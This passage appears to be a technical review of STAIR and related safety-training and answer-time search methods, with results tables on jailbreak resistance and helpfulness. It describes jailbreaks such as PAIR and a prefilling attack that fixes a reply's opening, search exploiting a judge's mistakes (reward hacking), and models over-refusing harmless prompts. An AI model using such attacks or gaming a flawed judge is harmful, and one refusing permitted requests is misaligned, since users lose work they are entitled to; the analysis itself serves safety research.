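The evidence for several rounds is much stronger on safety. The model trained for three rounds scored 0.15 higher on StrongReject than the one trained for a single round on all the prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the gain. Longer training is also an unlikely explanation, because extra passes over the first round's data lowered the score slightly. Several rounds probably help because each new set of trees contains mistakes the current model still makes, while pairs from an older model include many bad steps it would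 no longer write.

### The cost

The full training takes 30 hours on eight A800 graphics processors. Building a tree takes about 15 seconds on average. If each processor builds trees at that rate, the eight together take about 16 hours to build the 30,000 trees for the safety and helpfulness prompts. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that generating data takes most of the computation.

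A usable pair takes 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 0.40 seconds when the model writes and rates full answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tree adds little overhead. This comparison somewhat favors tree search. At these rates one tree yields about 32 pairs, all from a single prompt and many from the same ratings, and the model probably learns less from them than it would from 32 pairs from different prompts.

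It is also unclear whether trees are worth building, compared with training on the two rewards directly with reinforcement learning, as SafeSearch does. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses search to gather training examples, for agents that look up information. Zhang and colleagues compared STAIR with imitation, preference training and ordinary self-rewarding, but not with reinforcement learning on the same combined reward. A fair test would give both methods the same warmed-up model, prompts, judge and computing time. Trees should have the advantage when a single step decides whether a long chain of reasoning ends in harm, but they add much less for prompts that need only one reasoning step.

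### A process reward model from the same trees

Zhang and colleagues also use the trees to train STAIR's process reward model. They start from the Llama model after its third round and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r. They train the resulting model on 70,000 pairs from the trees of all three rounds.

These pairs differ from the ones that train the answering model. The two partial chains have the same number of steps but need not share any earlier reasoning. Only the gap between their values matters, and there is no minimum value for the better chain. This makes sense because the model has to rank whatever partial chains it receives, including two bad ones. The researchers added pairs of complete chains so that the model can also compare finished answers with different numbers of steps.

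The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)). It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. If the better chain scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.2, the model gives the better chain a 73 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, so the scores show which of two chains is better, but no particular score marks a chain as safe.

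The process reward model also learns the judge's systematic errors, because averaging over rollouts doesn't remove them from the node values. If the judge passes most harmful answers written as stories, a step that plans such a story can have a higher value than one that leads to refusals. Training on pairs like this teaches the process reward model to prefer the story, and it can then apply that preference to new prompts.

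Other reward models have also inherited biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features that often mislead reward models, including length, jargon and excessive agreement with the user, and traced the models' preference for them to the training data. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. They reduced the simpler biases after training, using few labelled examples. Leniency towards disguised harm may be too complex for this method, since it depends on what an answer means as well as how it looks.

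### When the judge is also the student

Training changes the judge along with the writer, so a small error in the judge's ratings could grow over repeated rounds. If the first judge accepts some debate-class bots as harmless, training on its ratings may make the next judge more likely to accept them too.

Wang and colleagues tracked ordinary self-rewarding over five rounds. Their Llama-3 model, about the same size as STAIR's, wrote five answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and trained on the best and worst. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, science, social understanding and mathematics.

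| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The decline was slight until the third round, then steep. The older Llama-2 declined sooner, from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds. Successive versions of the self-rewarding Llama-3 also rated answers inconsistently. The models from the first two rounds picked the same best and worst answers for only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

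CREAM, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, uses this disagreement as a warning. The current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers, and a number C between 0 and 1 measures how well their rankings agree. The training loss is C times the normal DPO loss plus 1 − C times the loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. With C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when σ, the model's implied probability that the preferred answer is better, equals 0.8, so training stops widening the gap between the two answers at that point. The normal DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even when the two answers are equally good.

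CREAM protects against unstable ratings, but a judge can be consistently wrong, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found when Llama 3 8B judged responses containing apologies. If successive judges share such a bias, CREAM treats their biased ratings as reliable. Outside information helped more when the model was weak. In the Llama-2 tests, a separate reward model, aided by the tests' own training labels, raised accuracy to 59.35 after two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.51.

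Other remedies also try to separate the judge from the writer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that self-rewarding models tend to over-reward their confident mistakes. Combining the rewards of several different models improved results by 6.2 per cent over the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6 per cent of training with verifiable answers. In STAIR, the closest equivalent would be a panel of judges from different model families.

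*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses another problem. As a model improves, its preferred and rejected answers become more alike, until it learns little from the pairs. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from an earlier model and preferred ones from a later model. In STAIR, a model that refused every plainly harmful request would produce trees full of refusals, and no pair would pass the minimum gap. Introducing jailbreak prompts in the later rounds probably helps keep useful contrasts in the data. Lowering the minimum gap to collect enough pairs would let in more noise.

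Drift is not inevitable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that the starting model's influence fades quickly over repeated rounds. It also proves that a single round can fail when the starting model is poor, and that the probability of failure shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. However, the early rounds in this theory stabilise the model by rewarding its own confident outputs, which could also reinforce a confident mistake about a disguised request. Llama-2's decline also shows that repeated rounds do not always avoid drift in practice.

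*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether a model's judgement changes along with its writing. Training made the stories of two model families more predictable, but it raised the models' preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point. As judges, though, the trained models became more sensitive to the length and order of the answers. Even an accurate reward may not be enough, because self-training can make a model worse through the dynamics of optimization alone, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

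STAIR's models showed no collapse over three rounds of training. Both models' StrongReject scores, graded by GPT-4o rather than by the models themselves, rose in every round. This is better than other results for small models would suggest. Wang and colleagues found that when models of this size graded answers in writing, as STAIR's do, performance fell in the first round. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding without STAIR's reasoning format, Llama reached only 0.46 on StrongReject, and Qwen's AlpacaEval score fell from 20 to 15 per cent. The warm-up, the averaging over rollouts and the thresholds may all have helped STAIR, but no experiment separates their effects on drift.

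Falling scores on InfoFlow, a test of judgement about privacy, could be an early sign of drift towards caution. Llama's score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, and Qwen's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the third round alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's much lower InfoFlow score partly to refusals of harmless privacy questions. The growing number of jailbreak prompts could also have made STAIR's models more cautious, even without any change in the judge.

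Having each round's judge rate the same human-labelled answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the judge flags more of the safe answers after every round, it has become more cautious. If its error rates stay the same while the model refuses more harmless requests, the more likely cause is the prompts or the choice of pairs.

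## Searching at answer time

A model trained with STAIR can answer without searching. Searching at answer time delays every response, so the choice of method depends on both the quality of the answers and how long users will wait.

### The cost of waiting

Best-of-N is the easiest method to run quickly because its answers do not depend on one another. If the hardware can generate all N at once, the user waits only for the longest answer and the scoring. Beam search has to pause after every reasoning step to score the continuations and drop most of them. Monte Carlo tree search is slower still because each round relies on the averages from earlier rounds.

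Zhang and colleagues measured the average time per prompt for the Llama model. In the last two rows, the process reward model did the scoring. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model generates one at a time.

| | Tokens, StrongReject | Time, StrongReject | Tokens, AlpacaEval | Time, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 303 | 0.25 s | 448 | 0.27 s |
| After three rounds, one answer | 320 | 0.31 s | 608 | 0.33 s |
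| Best-of-4 | | 0.63 s | | 0.80 s |
| Best-of-8 | | 1.07 s | | 1.49 s |

Best-of-4 takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds longer than a single answer from the trained model, and best-of-8 takes 0.8 to 1.2 seconds longer. Building a search tree takes 15 seconds, about 46 times as long as a single answer to a general request.

These times are probably shorter than a user would experience. Writing 608 tokens in 0.33 seconds is more than 1,800 tokens per second, much faster than a model of this size normally writes one answer. The researchers most likely processed many prompts together and divided the total time by the number of prompts, so the table is a better guide to computing time per prompt than to the wait. At, say, 50 tokens per second, one answer of 608 tokens would take 12 seconds. Best-of-4 would take only a little longer if the four answers ran side by side, but it would use about four times the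 computation. The user would also see nothing until the end, because the program cannot show an answer it may still discard.

Beam search has an advantage over best-of-n sampling when the reasoning is long. Suppose each step is correct 70 per cent of the time, one wrong step spoils the answer, and the scores are always correct. With ten steps, only 3 per cent of chains are fully correct, and best-of-8 finds one 20 per cent of the time. A beam of two with four continuations each succeeds about 99 per cent of the time because it drops wrong steps as they appear. With a single step, best-of-8 already succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so beam search can improve on it very little. STAIR's published examples have one or two reasoning steps for most prompts, which favours best-of-n, the simpler method.

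### STAIR's gains from search

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-N and beam search on the Llama model after its third round of training, with one reward model choosing the answers. They lowered the temperature to 0.6 from the 1.2 used to build trees. Both methods improved safety and helpfulness, raising the StrongReject score by about 0.06 and the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 3 percentage points.

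The researchers matched the two methods by the number of reasoning steps written. By this measure, best-of-8 uses as much compute as a beam of two with four continuations each. The measure leaves out the compute used for scoring, which is not negligible because the process reward model is about as large as the answering model.

Beam search raised the average StrongReject score across two jailbreak attacks from 0.8798 to 0.9391, which roughly halved the gap to a perfect score. Most of the gain came on PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it finds a disguise that works. The score against PAIR rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Against the other attack, which misrepresents the purpose of the request, the score rose only from 0.968 to 0.979 because there was little room for improvement. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, averaged 0.9359 on the same attacks.

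Search adds less than further training does. After format training, best-of-4 search raised the model's StrongReject score by 0.019, while one round of step-level preference training raised it by 0.042 without slowing down answers. An operator who can train the model should therefore do that first and then consider search as an addition.

### Self-scores or a process reward model

STAIR's model could also rate its own answers at answer time, as it does during training. Zhang and colleagues compared these self-ratings with the process reward model in best-of-4, using two early versions of the Llama model.

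| Model and selection | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Format training, one answer | 0.6536 | 30.02% |
| Format training, self-scores | 0.6719 | 30.57% |
| Format training, process reward model | 0.6727 | 30.95% |
| One round, one answer | 0.6955 | 32.86% |
| One round, self-scores | 0.7370 | 32.03% |
| One round, process reward model | 0.7384 | 33.11% |

Self-scoring and the process reward model worked almost equally well for safety. On the once-trained model, self-scoring lowered helpfulness by 0.8 points, while the process reward model raised it by 0.25. Zhang and colleagues explain that a self-score is a single noisy rating, whereas the process reward model learned from ratings averaged over many rollouts. They conclude that training a process reward model is necessary.

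Tied scores are another possible explanation. Self-scoring uses five helpfulness grades, so safe answers can have only five different scores. Four answers to an ordinary request will often tie, and the program then has to choose without information about which is better. The process reward model gives a continuous score, so ties are rare. Self-scoring can still pick out refusals of harmful requests because the safety label separates them from harmful answers by at least 2 points.

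Ties alone would not make best-of-4 worse than a single answer. But the single answers in this test came from greedy decoding, while best-of-4 chose among sampled answers. If sampled answers are slightly worse on average, choosing among them with a nearly random score would lower the result.

The difference in helpfulness may also be due to chance. The two kinds of score differ by 1.1 points on the once-trained model, less than the 1.6-point discrepancy noted earlier between the paper's figures for that model. The process reward model also came from the thrice-trained model, while the self-scores came from the weaker models under test. A fairer comparison would use the thrice-trained model for both.

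Lower compute use is a better reason to prefer the process reward model. Self-scoring requires two written assessments per answer, so best-of-4 requires four answers and eight assessments. The process reward model scores answers without generating text and, unlike STAIR's self-scoring prompts, can also guide a beam search.

### When tree search loses to best-of-N

STAIR found no clear difference between beam search and best-of-N, but *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that best-of-N was clearly better. *SAFFRON-1* concerns only safety. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, and a much smaller safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the text.

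The attack in these tests fixes the start of the answer. For a question about distributing pirated films, the attacker makes the reply begin with "Step 1: Prepare the content:" and the model continues from there. This gets past the first few words, where a trained refusal is strongest. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier researchers had used this simple method against Claude 3 and 3.5 with a 100 per cent success rate.

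The researchers measured computation in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations. At about 90 TFLOP, the attack succeeded roughly 50 per cent of the time against best-of-N, 70 per cent against beam search and 80 per cent against Monte Carlo tree search. Increasing the number of continuations beam search explored per partial answer from two to four lowered the attack's success rate from 78 to 56 per cent, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

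These percentages are imprecise because the tests used only a tenth of a collection of harmful prompts, and the published rates are consistent with a sample of 32. But the methods ranked in the same order on larger sets.

| Method, at equal computation | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
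| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of tree search to how often it calls the reward model. Best-of-N calls it once for each finished answer, while tree search calls it for every continuation it considers, including those it immediately drops. At that rate, even a reward model with one eighth of the answering model's parameters uses a lot of compute. The researchers add that safety questions have no fixed answer, so a search cannot check its results by majority vote, as it often can in mathematics. The lack of a vote may explain why tree search helps less with safety than with mathematics, but not why it did worse than best-of-N, which did not use a vote here either.

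### Scoring every next token at once

Saffron-1 reduces the number of calls by using a reward model that returns a separate score for every possible next token, rather than one score for the text so far. Suppose a search keeps eight partial answers, considers ten next tokens for each and continues for 32 tokens. An ordinary process reward model needs 8 × 10 × 32 = 2,560 calls, while Saffron-1 needs 8 × 32 = 256.

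To train this model, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard assign 4 million scores to partial texts from a public collection of conversations. They then trained a copy of Llama Guard to predict each text's score one token in advance. Only the token that actually came next has a known score, so the training adjusts only the prediction for that token. Most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's scores, which ranged from about −10 to 10.

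The search considers only tokens to which the answering model assigns high probability, and keeps the partial answers with the highest predicted safety. It also stores the intermediate calculations for beginnings that partial answers share, so the models do not process the same text twice. To reduce the attack success rate to about 40 per cent, Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP, compared with 190 for best-of-N.

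Widening the search further continued to reduce successful attacks. On HEx-PHI, attacks succeeded 83 per cent of the time with one partial answer at a time, 56 per cent with eight and 34 per cent with 64. That last rate is still a serious weakness, and the answers in these tests had at most 32 new tokens, so an answer that began with a refusal could have turned harmful later. The paper also names no separate judge for counting successful attacks. If Llama Guard both guided the search and counted the successes, the figures could understate the remaining harm.

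Qiu and colleagues compared example replies to harmful prompts from Saffron-1 and DeepAlign, a method that trains models against this attack, but did not measure helpfulness on a benchmark. DeepAlign's replies were repetitive, and 77 per cent began with the same refusal sentence. Saffron-1's replies were more varied and sometimes more useful, for instance in directing a suicidal user to support. These examples are weak evidence of how Saffron-1 handles ordinary requests. If a user asks for the weather-station program, nearly every continuation is safe, and Saffron-1 would choose between likely tokens based on tiny differences in their safety scores. This could make the code worse, and the tests would not have detected it.

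### Why the two results differ

STAIR searches over reasoning steps, which are usually much longer than the entire 32-token answers in the Saffron-1 tests. The process reward model needs to score only a few continuations per answer, so scoring adds little to the computation needed to write them. Scoring can take a large share of the computation when a search works with single tokens or short fragments. Zhang and colleagues count only the steps written when they measure computation, while Qiu and colleagues also include the reward model.

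The attacks also differ. STAIR was tested on disguised prompts, so its model could reason about the request before answering. An attacker who fixes the start of the answer can skip that reasoning, and the search then has to turn a reply that has begun to comply into a refusal. Neither paper tests its method against the other's attack.

Search also depends on the model writing some safe answers to choose from. After three rounds of training, STAIR's model refuses most disguised requests, so eight attempts will usually include a refusal. Llama 3 complied with about 90 per cent of the HEx-PHI prompts under attack. If every answer had an independent 10.3 per cent chance of being safe and the judge made no mistakes, all 32 attempts at a prompt would be harmful only 3 per cent of the time. Yet best-of-N with 32 attempts per prompt failed on 58 per cent of these prompts. Unless the judge often chose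 a harmful answer over a safe one, the model must almost never have produced a safe answer to many of them.

In both systems, the protection works only when the developer controls how the model runs. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the search, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Safety training is harder to remove because it is part of the model's parameters.

### Rewinding and safety budgets

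Before STAIR, *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used tree search at answer time to make a model's text safer without training. RAIN divides an answer into short runs of tokens. The model generates several possible next runs, classifies the text so far as harmful or harmless, and rewinds to try another branch. After enough attempts, it adds one run to the answer, favouring those the search visited most, and repeats the process from there.

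The model judges the text by choosing between two options, labelled A and B. RAIN asks twice with the labels swapped and averages the results, because a model may prefer one letter whatever it stands for. "Harmless" counts as 1 and "harmful" as −1. The search picks the branch with the highest value of

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where v is the branch's average score, n is its number of visits, N is the total for all the alternatives at that point, and p is the probability that the model gives to the text. Unlike STAIR's rule, this one includes p, so the search tries likely wording first. That may help to preserve fluent and useful answers, since RAIN has no separate helpfulness score.

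RAIN also makes the search more efficient by sharing scores between similar branches. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.5 after two visits, and a similar branch has just received a score of −1. If RAIN counts the new score as half a visit, the first branch's average falls to (0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. With RAIN, the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B, an early open model, rose from 82 to 97 per cent on a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, with no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4, rather than LLaMA itself, graded these answers.

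RAIN treats safety as an average to maximise. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead give each answer a fixed safety budget. Every new piece of text has a safety cost, and their system, InferenceGuard, subtracts the cost from what remains. For example, an answer might start with a budget of 1 and have 0.3 left after several sentences. A next sentence with a cost of 0.4 would exceed the budget, so the system treats it as infinitely bad, however helpful it is. A sentence with a cost of 0.1 is acceptable and competes with other acceptable sentences on helpfulness. (The full formula can also give later costs less weight.)

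InferenceGuard applies the budget to each answer separately, whereas the adjustable penalties of methods such as Safe RLHF can allow a few very unsafe answers if the average is good. InferenceGuard can use a small additional network to estimate how well an answer will turn out from the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It combines these estimates with beam search or a similar method and leaves the language model unchanged.

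The paper proves that such a system can keep answers within the budget "almost surely", or with a probability approaching one. The central argument is short. If exceeding the budget has an infinite cost, any way of answering with a finite average cost can exceed it only with probability zero. The proof assumes that

- a cost function can score unfinished text, and its costs are never negative, so later text cannot earn back part of the budget
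- the internal state that the additional network reads contains everything needed to predict the costs and the next state
- some way of answering has a finite average cost, and the system finds the best one.

A real system meets these conditions only approximately. It has to replace the infinite cost with a large number, a step for which Ji and colleagues give a separate argument. Beam search also considers only a few continuations, and all of them may exceed the budget. In their experiments, 91.04 per cent of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 per cent were safe with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Their work does not cover jailbreaks.

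The guarantee covers the measured cost, which can differ from the actual harm. If the cost function assigns zero to a harmful story, the story stays within any budget.

### Selecting the judge's mistakes

With more candidates, best-of-N is more likely to find one that the judge has badly overrated. *Over-optimisation* means selecting so strongly by an imperfect score that the real quality falls. It is also called reward hacking when the search or the model exploits flaws in the score.

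Suppose a model writes eight detailed harmful answers to a disguised request, and the judge has a 10 per cent chance of passing each one as safe, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. Adding a plain refusal as a ninth candidate would not help in those cases, because STAIR's formula gives the refusal a reward of 1 and a fully detailed harmful answer mislabelled as safe a reward of 3.

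In a more typical case, the model might refuse a disguised request 70 per cent of the time and write detailed harmful answers otherwise. With the same judge, two or three candidates make the system safer because at least one is usually a refusal. With many candidates, the judge's mistakes start to outweigh this benefit. The first column of results in the table shows how often the system would give a harmful answer if it always chose the highest-scoring candidate. The other two columns show remedies in which the program sends a standard refusal if no candidate passes.

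| Candidates | Highest score wins | With a second, independent judge as a veto | Random choice among answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 8 | 22% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 16 | 39% | 4.7% | 4% |
| 32 | 62% | 9.2% | 4% |

When the system picks the highest-scoring candidate, it works best with three candidates, and with 12 or more it is less safe than with a single answer. This is the inverse scaling that Wei and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey. STAIR's results show no such decline over the range Zhang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o graded the answers independently, so a large decline would probably have shown up.

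Best-of-N can also make a rare systematic mistake common. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers to some request are harmful stories, and the judge wrongly labels 90 per cent of these as safe and gives them the top reward. A single attempt then produces a mislabelled story 1.8 per cent of the time. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one is 44 per cent, and best-of-N will select it over any number of plain refusals.

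### Limiting over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. The best number, N, depends on the judge's error rate, so an operator should test several values with human ratings or a judge not used for selection. The selecting judge's own scores are no use here because the highest score never falls as candidates are added. If the independent ratings start to fall while those scores still rise, N is too large.

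The veto works well in the table because the two judges' mistakes are independent. Each judge passes 10 per cent of harmful answers, so only 1 per cent get past both. If the second judge also passed two thirds of the harmful answers the first one missed, as in the hypothetical audit described earlier, the failure rate with eight candidates would be 15 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent. A veto also adds false alarms, as in the audit. Running the second judge only on the winning answer would save time, but the program would then need to move on to the next-best answer after each veto.

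Choosing randomly among the answers that pass the safety check keeps the failure rate near 4 per cent for any number of candidates, because an unsafe answer that passes by mistake is no longer chosen just for being more detailed. But the system also stops favouring the most helpful answer to harmless requests. A compromise would be to choose randomly only when the candidates include both refusals and detailed answers, since that mixture suggests the request is risky.

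Conservative scoring lowers the reward when the evidence for it is weak. With several judges, for example, the program can use the lowest score instead of the average. If three judges give an answer 3, 3 and −3, the average is 1, the same score as a plain refusal, while the lowest score rules the answer out. Saffron-1, by Qiu and colleagues, applies the idea more strictly and gives a score of minus infinity to every token that does not occur in the reward model's training texts. Qiu and colleagues prove that part of the model's prediction for such a token never changes during training, so its score can be arbitrary. The rule prevents the search from exploiting scores that have no basis in the data, but it would also block harmless text in languages missing from the training texts, and it does not correct wrong scores for words that do occur in them.

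An audit of randomly chosen answers will underestimate the problem, because the judge's mistakes are more common among the answers that the search selects. In the example with eight candidates, harmful answers that the judge has passed make up 3 per cent of all answers but 22 per cent of those that users receive. Auditors should therefore also sample from the selected answers, using the same number of candidates as the live system.

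## Measuring the trade-off between safety and helpfulness

Safety and helpfulness trade off when a developer can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The developer needs more than one trained model to find out whether a method has eased this trade-off. For example, the developer might train the same model three times with the same method, giving safety more weight each time.

| Weight on safety | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered well |
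|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 90% |
| Medium | 80% | 85% |
| High | 90% | 70% |

These pairs lie on the method's *frontier*, the best combinations of safety and helpfulness it can reach. Changing the weight moves the model along the frontier. A better method shifts the whole frontier, so a model can be more helpful at the same level of safety.

Suppose a new method produces a model that handles 88 per cent of harmful requests safely and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones well. This model is safer and less helpful than the low-weight model, but it achieves a better trade-off than raising the weight would. Going by the other two rows, a model trained with the old method to reach 88 per cent safety would answer only about 73 per cent of harmless requests well.

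Comparing two models can also mislead when both scores rise, because the older model may have been below its own method's frontier. Better training data or a different weight might have produced the same gain without a new method. Most of STAIR's published results are comparisons of this kind, in which each trained model is a single point.

### STAIR's main results

Zhang and colleagues compared STAIR with four other ways of training the same two models: imitating example answers, ordinary preference training, SACPO, and self-rewarding without reasoning steps. The table shows five of their ten benchmarks. The XSTest and WildChat columns show the share of harmful prompts the model refused. The WildChat prompts are highly toxic messages from real conversations.

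| Model and training | StrongReject | XSTest, harmful half | WildChat | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.4054 | 88.0% | 47.94% | 25.55% | 85.60% |
| Imitation | 0.4698 | 94.5% | 50.68% | 9.21% | 72.02% |
| Preference training | 0.5054 | 86.0% | 54.79% | 15.26% | 84.15% |
| SACPO | 0.7264 | 88.5% | 58.45% | 20.44% | 86.50% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.4633 | 99.0% | 49.77% | 26.41% | 88.10% |
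| STAIR, warm-up only | 0.6536 | 85.5% | 50.68% | 31.21% | 86.05% |
| STAIR, three rounds | 0.8798 | 99.0% | 69.86% | 38.66% | 87.64% |
| Qwen, original | 0.3808 | 72.5% | 47.49% | 20.06% | 87.49% |
| Imitation | 0.4952 | 84.0% | 58.45% | 8.94% | 82.34% |
| Preference training | 0.5026 | 69.0% | 66.21% | 11.48% | 81.43% |
| SACPO | 0.5577 | 75.0% | 60.27% | 17.04% | 85.22% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.5062 | 96.0% | 52.51% | 14.69% | 87.34% |
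| STAIR, warm-up only | 0.7356 | 83.5% | 62.56% | 20.31% | 84.61% |
| STAIR, three rounds | 0.8486 | 99.0% | 80.56% | 26.31% | 85.75% |

With both base models, STAIR had the highest scores on StrongReject and AlpacaEval after three rounds. The other methods mostly made the models safer but less helpful. The exception is self-rewarding on Llama, which improved both scores slightly.

SACPO's weight on safety is adjustable, and Zhang and colleagues tested one setting. A lower weight might have made the Llama model trained with SACPO more helpful, and a higher one might have made it safer. But STAIR scored higher on both measures, so SACPO could not match it just by trading one for the other and would also need better training at a given weight.

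Llama models trained with Self-rewarding and STAIR both refused 99 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts, but under jailbreaks they scored 0.46 and 0.88 respectively on StrongReject. Refusal rates on plainly harmful requests are therefore a poor measure of resistance to disguised ones.

Results on most of the other benchmarks were also better with STAIR. On AdvGLUE, which tests whether a model copes with deliberately misleading changes to a text, Llama's score rose from 58 to 69 per cent and Qwen's from 67 to 74. Both models also improved on a test of whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless.

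The sharp drop in helpfulness after imitation and preference training may exaggerate the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting objectives, but the training answers also differed. Imitation and preference training used the highest-rated existing answers in UltraFeedback as helpfulness examples, while STAIR's warm-up used answers by GPT-4o. If the UltraFeedback answers were worse than Llama's own, imitating them would have lowered its AlpacaEval score even without any safety data. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by training a model on the UltraFeedback answers alone, or on GPT-4o's answers without the reasoning steps.

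### How much the warm-up contributes

The warm-up alone gave Llama slightly more than half of its safety gain and 43 per cent of its gain on AlpacaEval. At that stage, STAIR was more helpful than SACPO but less safe. STAIR overtook SACPO on safety in the second round of self-improvement, with a StrongReject score of 0.80.

Qwen's AlpacaEval score followed a different pattern, barely changing during the warm-up, from 20.06 to 20.31 per cent, and then rising to 26.31 per cent over the three rounds. However, the original Qwen reached 25.97 per cent when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, so STAIR's full training added only about a third of a percentage point over prompting. The training also improved safety, which the prompt alone did not.

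The same prompt lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score to 22.04 per cent, so reasoning does not always make answers more helpful. The evidence that STAIR itself improves helpfulness is therefore much stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

### Varying the share of safety data

STAIR comes closest to measuring a frontier between safety and helpfulness in an experiment on the warm-up. Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of safety examples in the training data and tested Llama on StrongReject and AlpacaEval each time. They found a trade-off between the two scores, but both were higher than the original model's at every proportion they tried.

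The trade-off still exists after the warm-up, although the model starts from a better position. The results across data proportions are better evidence of a shift than any single row of the main table, because they don't depend on one fortunate mix of data. But they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, since GPT-4o wrote the training answers at every proportion.

The researchers did not repeat the experiment for the three rounds of self-improvement or for the competing methods, so SACPO's frontier and the effect of tree search on STAIR's frontier are unknown. If the search mainly found better refusals, it could make the model safer while steepening the trade-off, and the warm-up experiment could not detect that.

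### Harmless requests that look dangerous

XSTest pairs harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a process, with harmful counterparts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). This shows whether a model responds to the user's intent or to the word. The test needs both kinds of prompt because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful half of the benchmark, as the appendix to the conference version confirms, and they counted partial refusals as refusals. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how often STAIR's models refuse the harmless half. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful half and on their other three safety benchmarks.

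Training can also encourage the model to refuse harmless questions. According to the appendix, STAIR's judge is instructed to label an answer to a harmful question unsafe unless it directly refuses. If the judge misclassifies a harmless question as harmful, these instructions lead it to penalise a good answer.

A model that refused ordinary requests would score poorly on AlpacaEval and the mathematics test, and STAIR did well on both. But these tests contain few requests that look dangerous. The best clue to excessive caution in the main table is InfoFlow, which measures how closely a model's judgements about sharing private information correlate with people's. Scores fell in the later rounds, from 0.7998 to 0.7395 for Llama and from 0.8646 to 0.7644 for Qwen. The drop could reflect growing caution, but a correlation can fall for other reasons, and both models still finished above their original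 scores.

Over-refusal is common enough in related methods that we can't assume it is low in STAIR. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety methods, SafePath and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original model refused 1.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 41.2 per cent after training with SafePath and 36.4 per cent with STAR-1. Both trained versions always responded safely when the harmful request was stated directly, but did so less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), existing training methods also made models much less willing to answer harmless prompts.

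Over-refusal depends partly on the original model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) found only marginal differences in over-refusal between defences applied to Qwen3, which already had strong safety training.

### How an average can hide refusals

In this invented example, a developer tests a model before and after safety training on four types of request.

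| Type of request and desired result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, handled safely | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful in disguise, handled safely | 60% | 90% |
| Ordinary and harmless, answered well | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless but alarming, answered well | 92% | 70% |
| Average of the first three | 81.7% | 93.0% |
| Average of all four | 84.3% | 87.3% |

If the developer's test leaves out harmless requests that sound alarming, the model seems to have become much safer without becoming less helpful. Including these requests makes the gain in the average score smaller, but the average still rises even though the model now fails on 30 per cent of them, up from 8 per cent.

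The effect on users depends on how common each type of request is. Out of 10,000 requests, perhaps 9,400 are ordinary, 500 are harmless but alarming, 80 are plainly harmful and 20 are harmful in disguise. With that mix, the training prevents about 9 harmful answers and spoils 110 useful ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers concern weapons but not if they concern rude jokes, so the developer needs separate figures for each type to decide.

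### How precise the figures are

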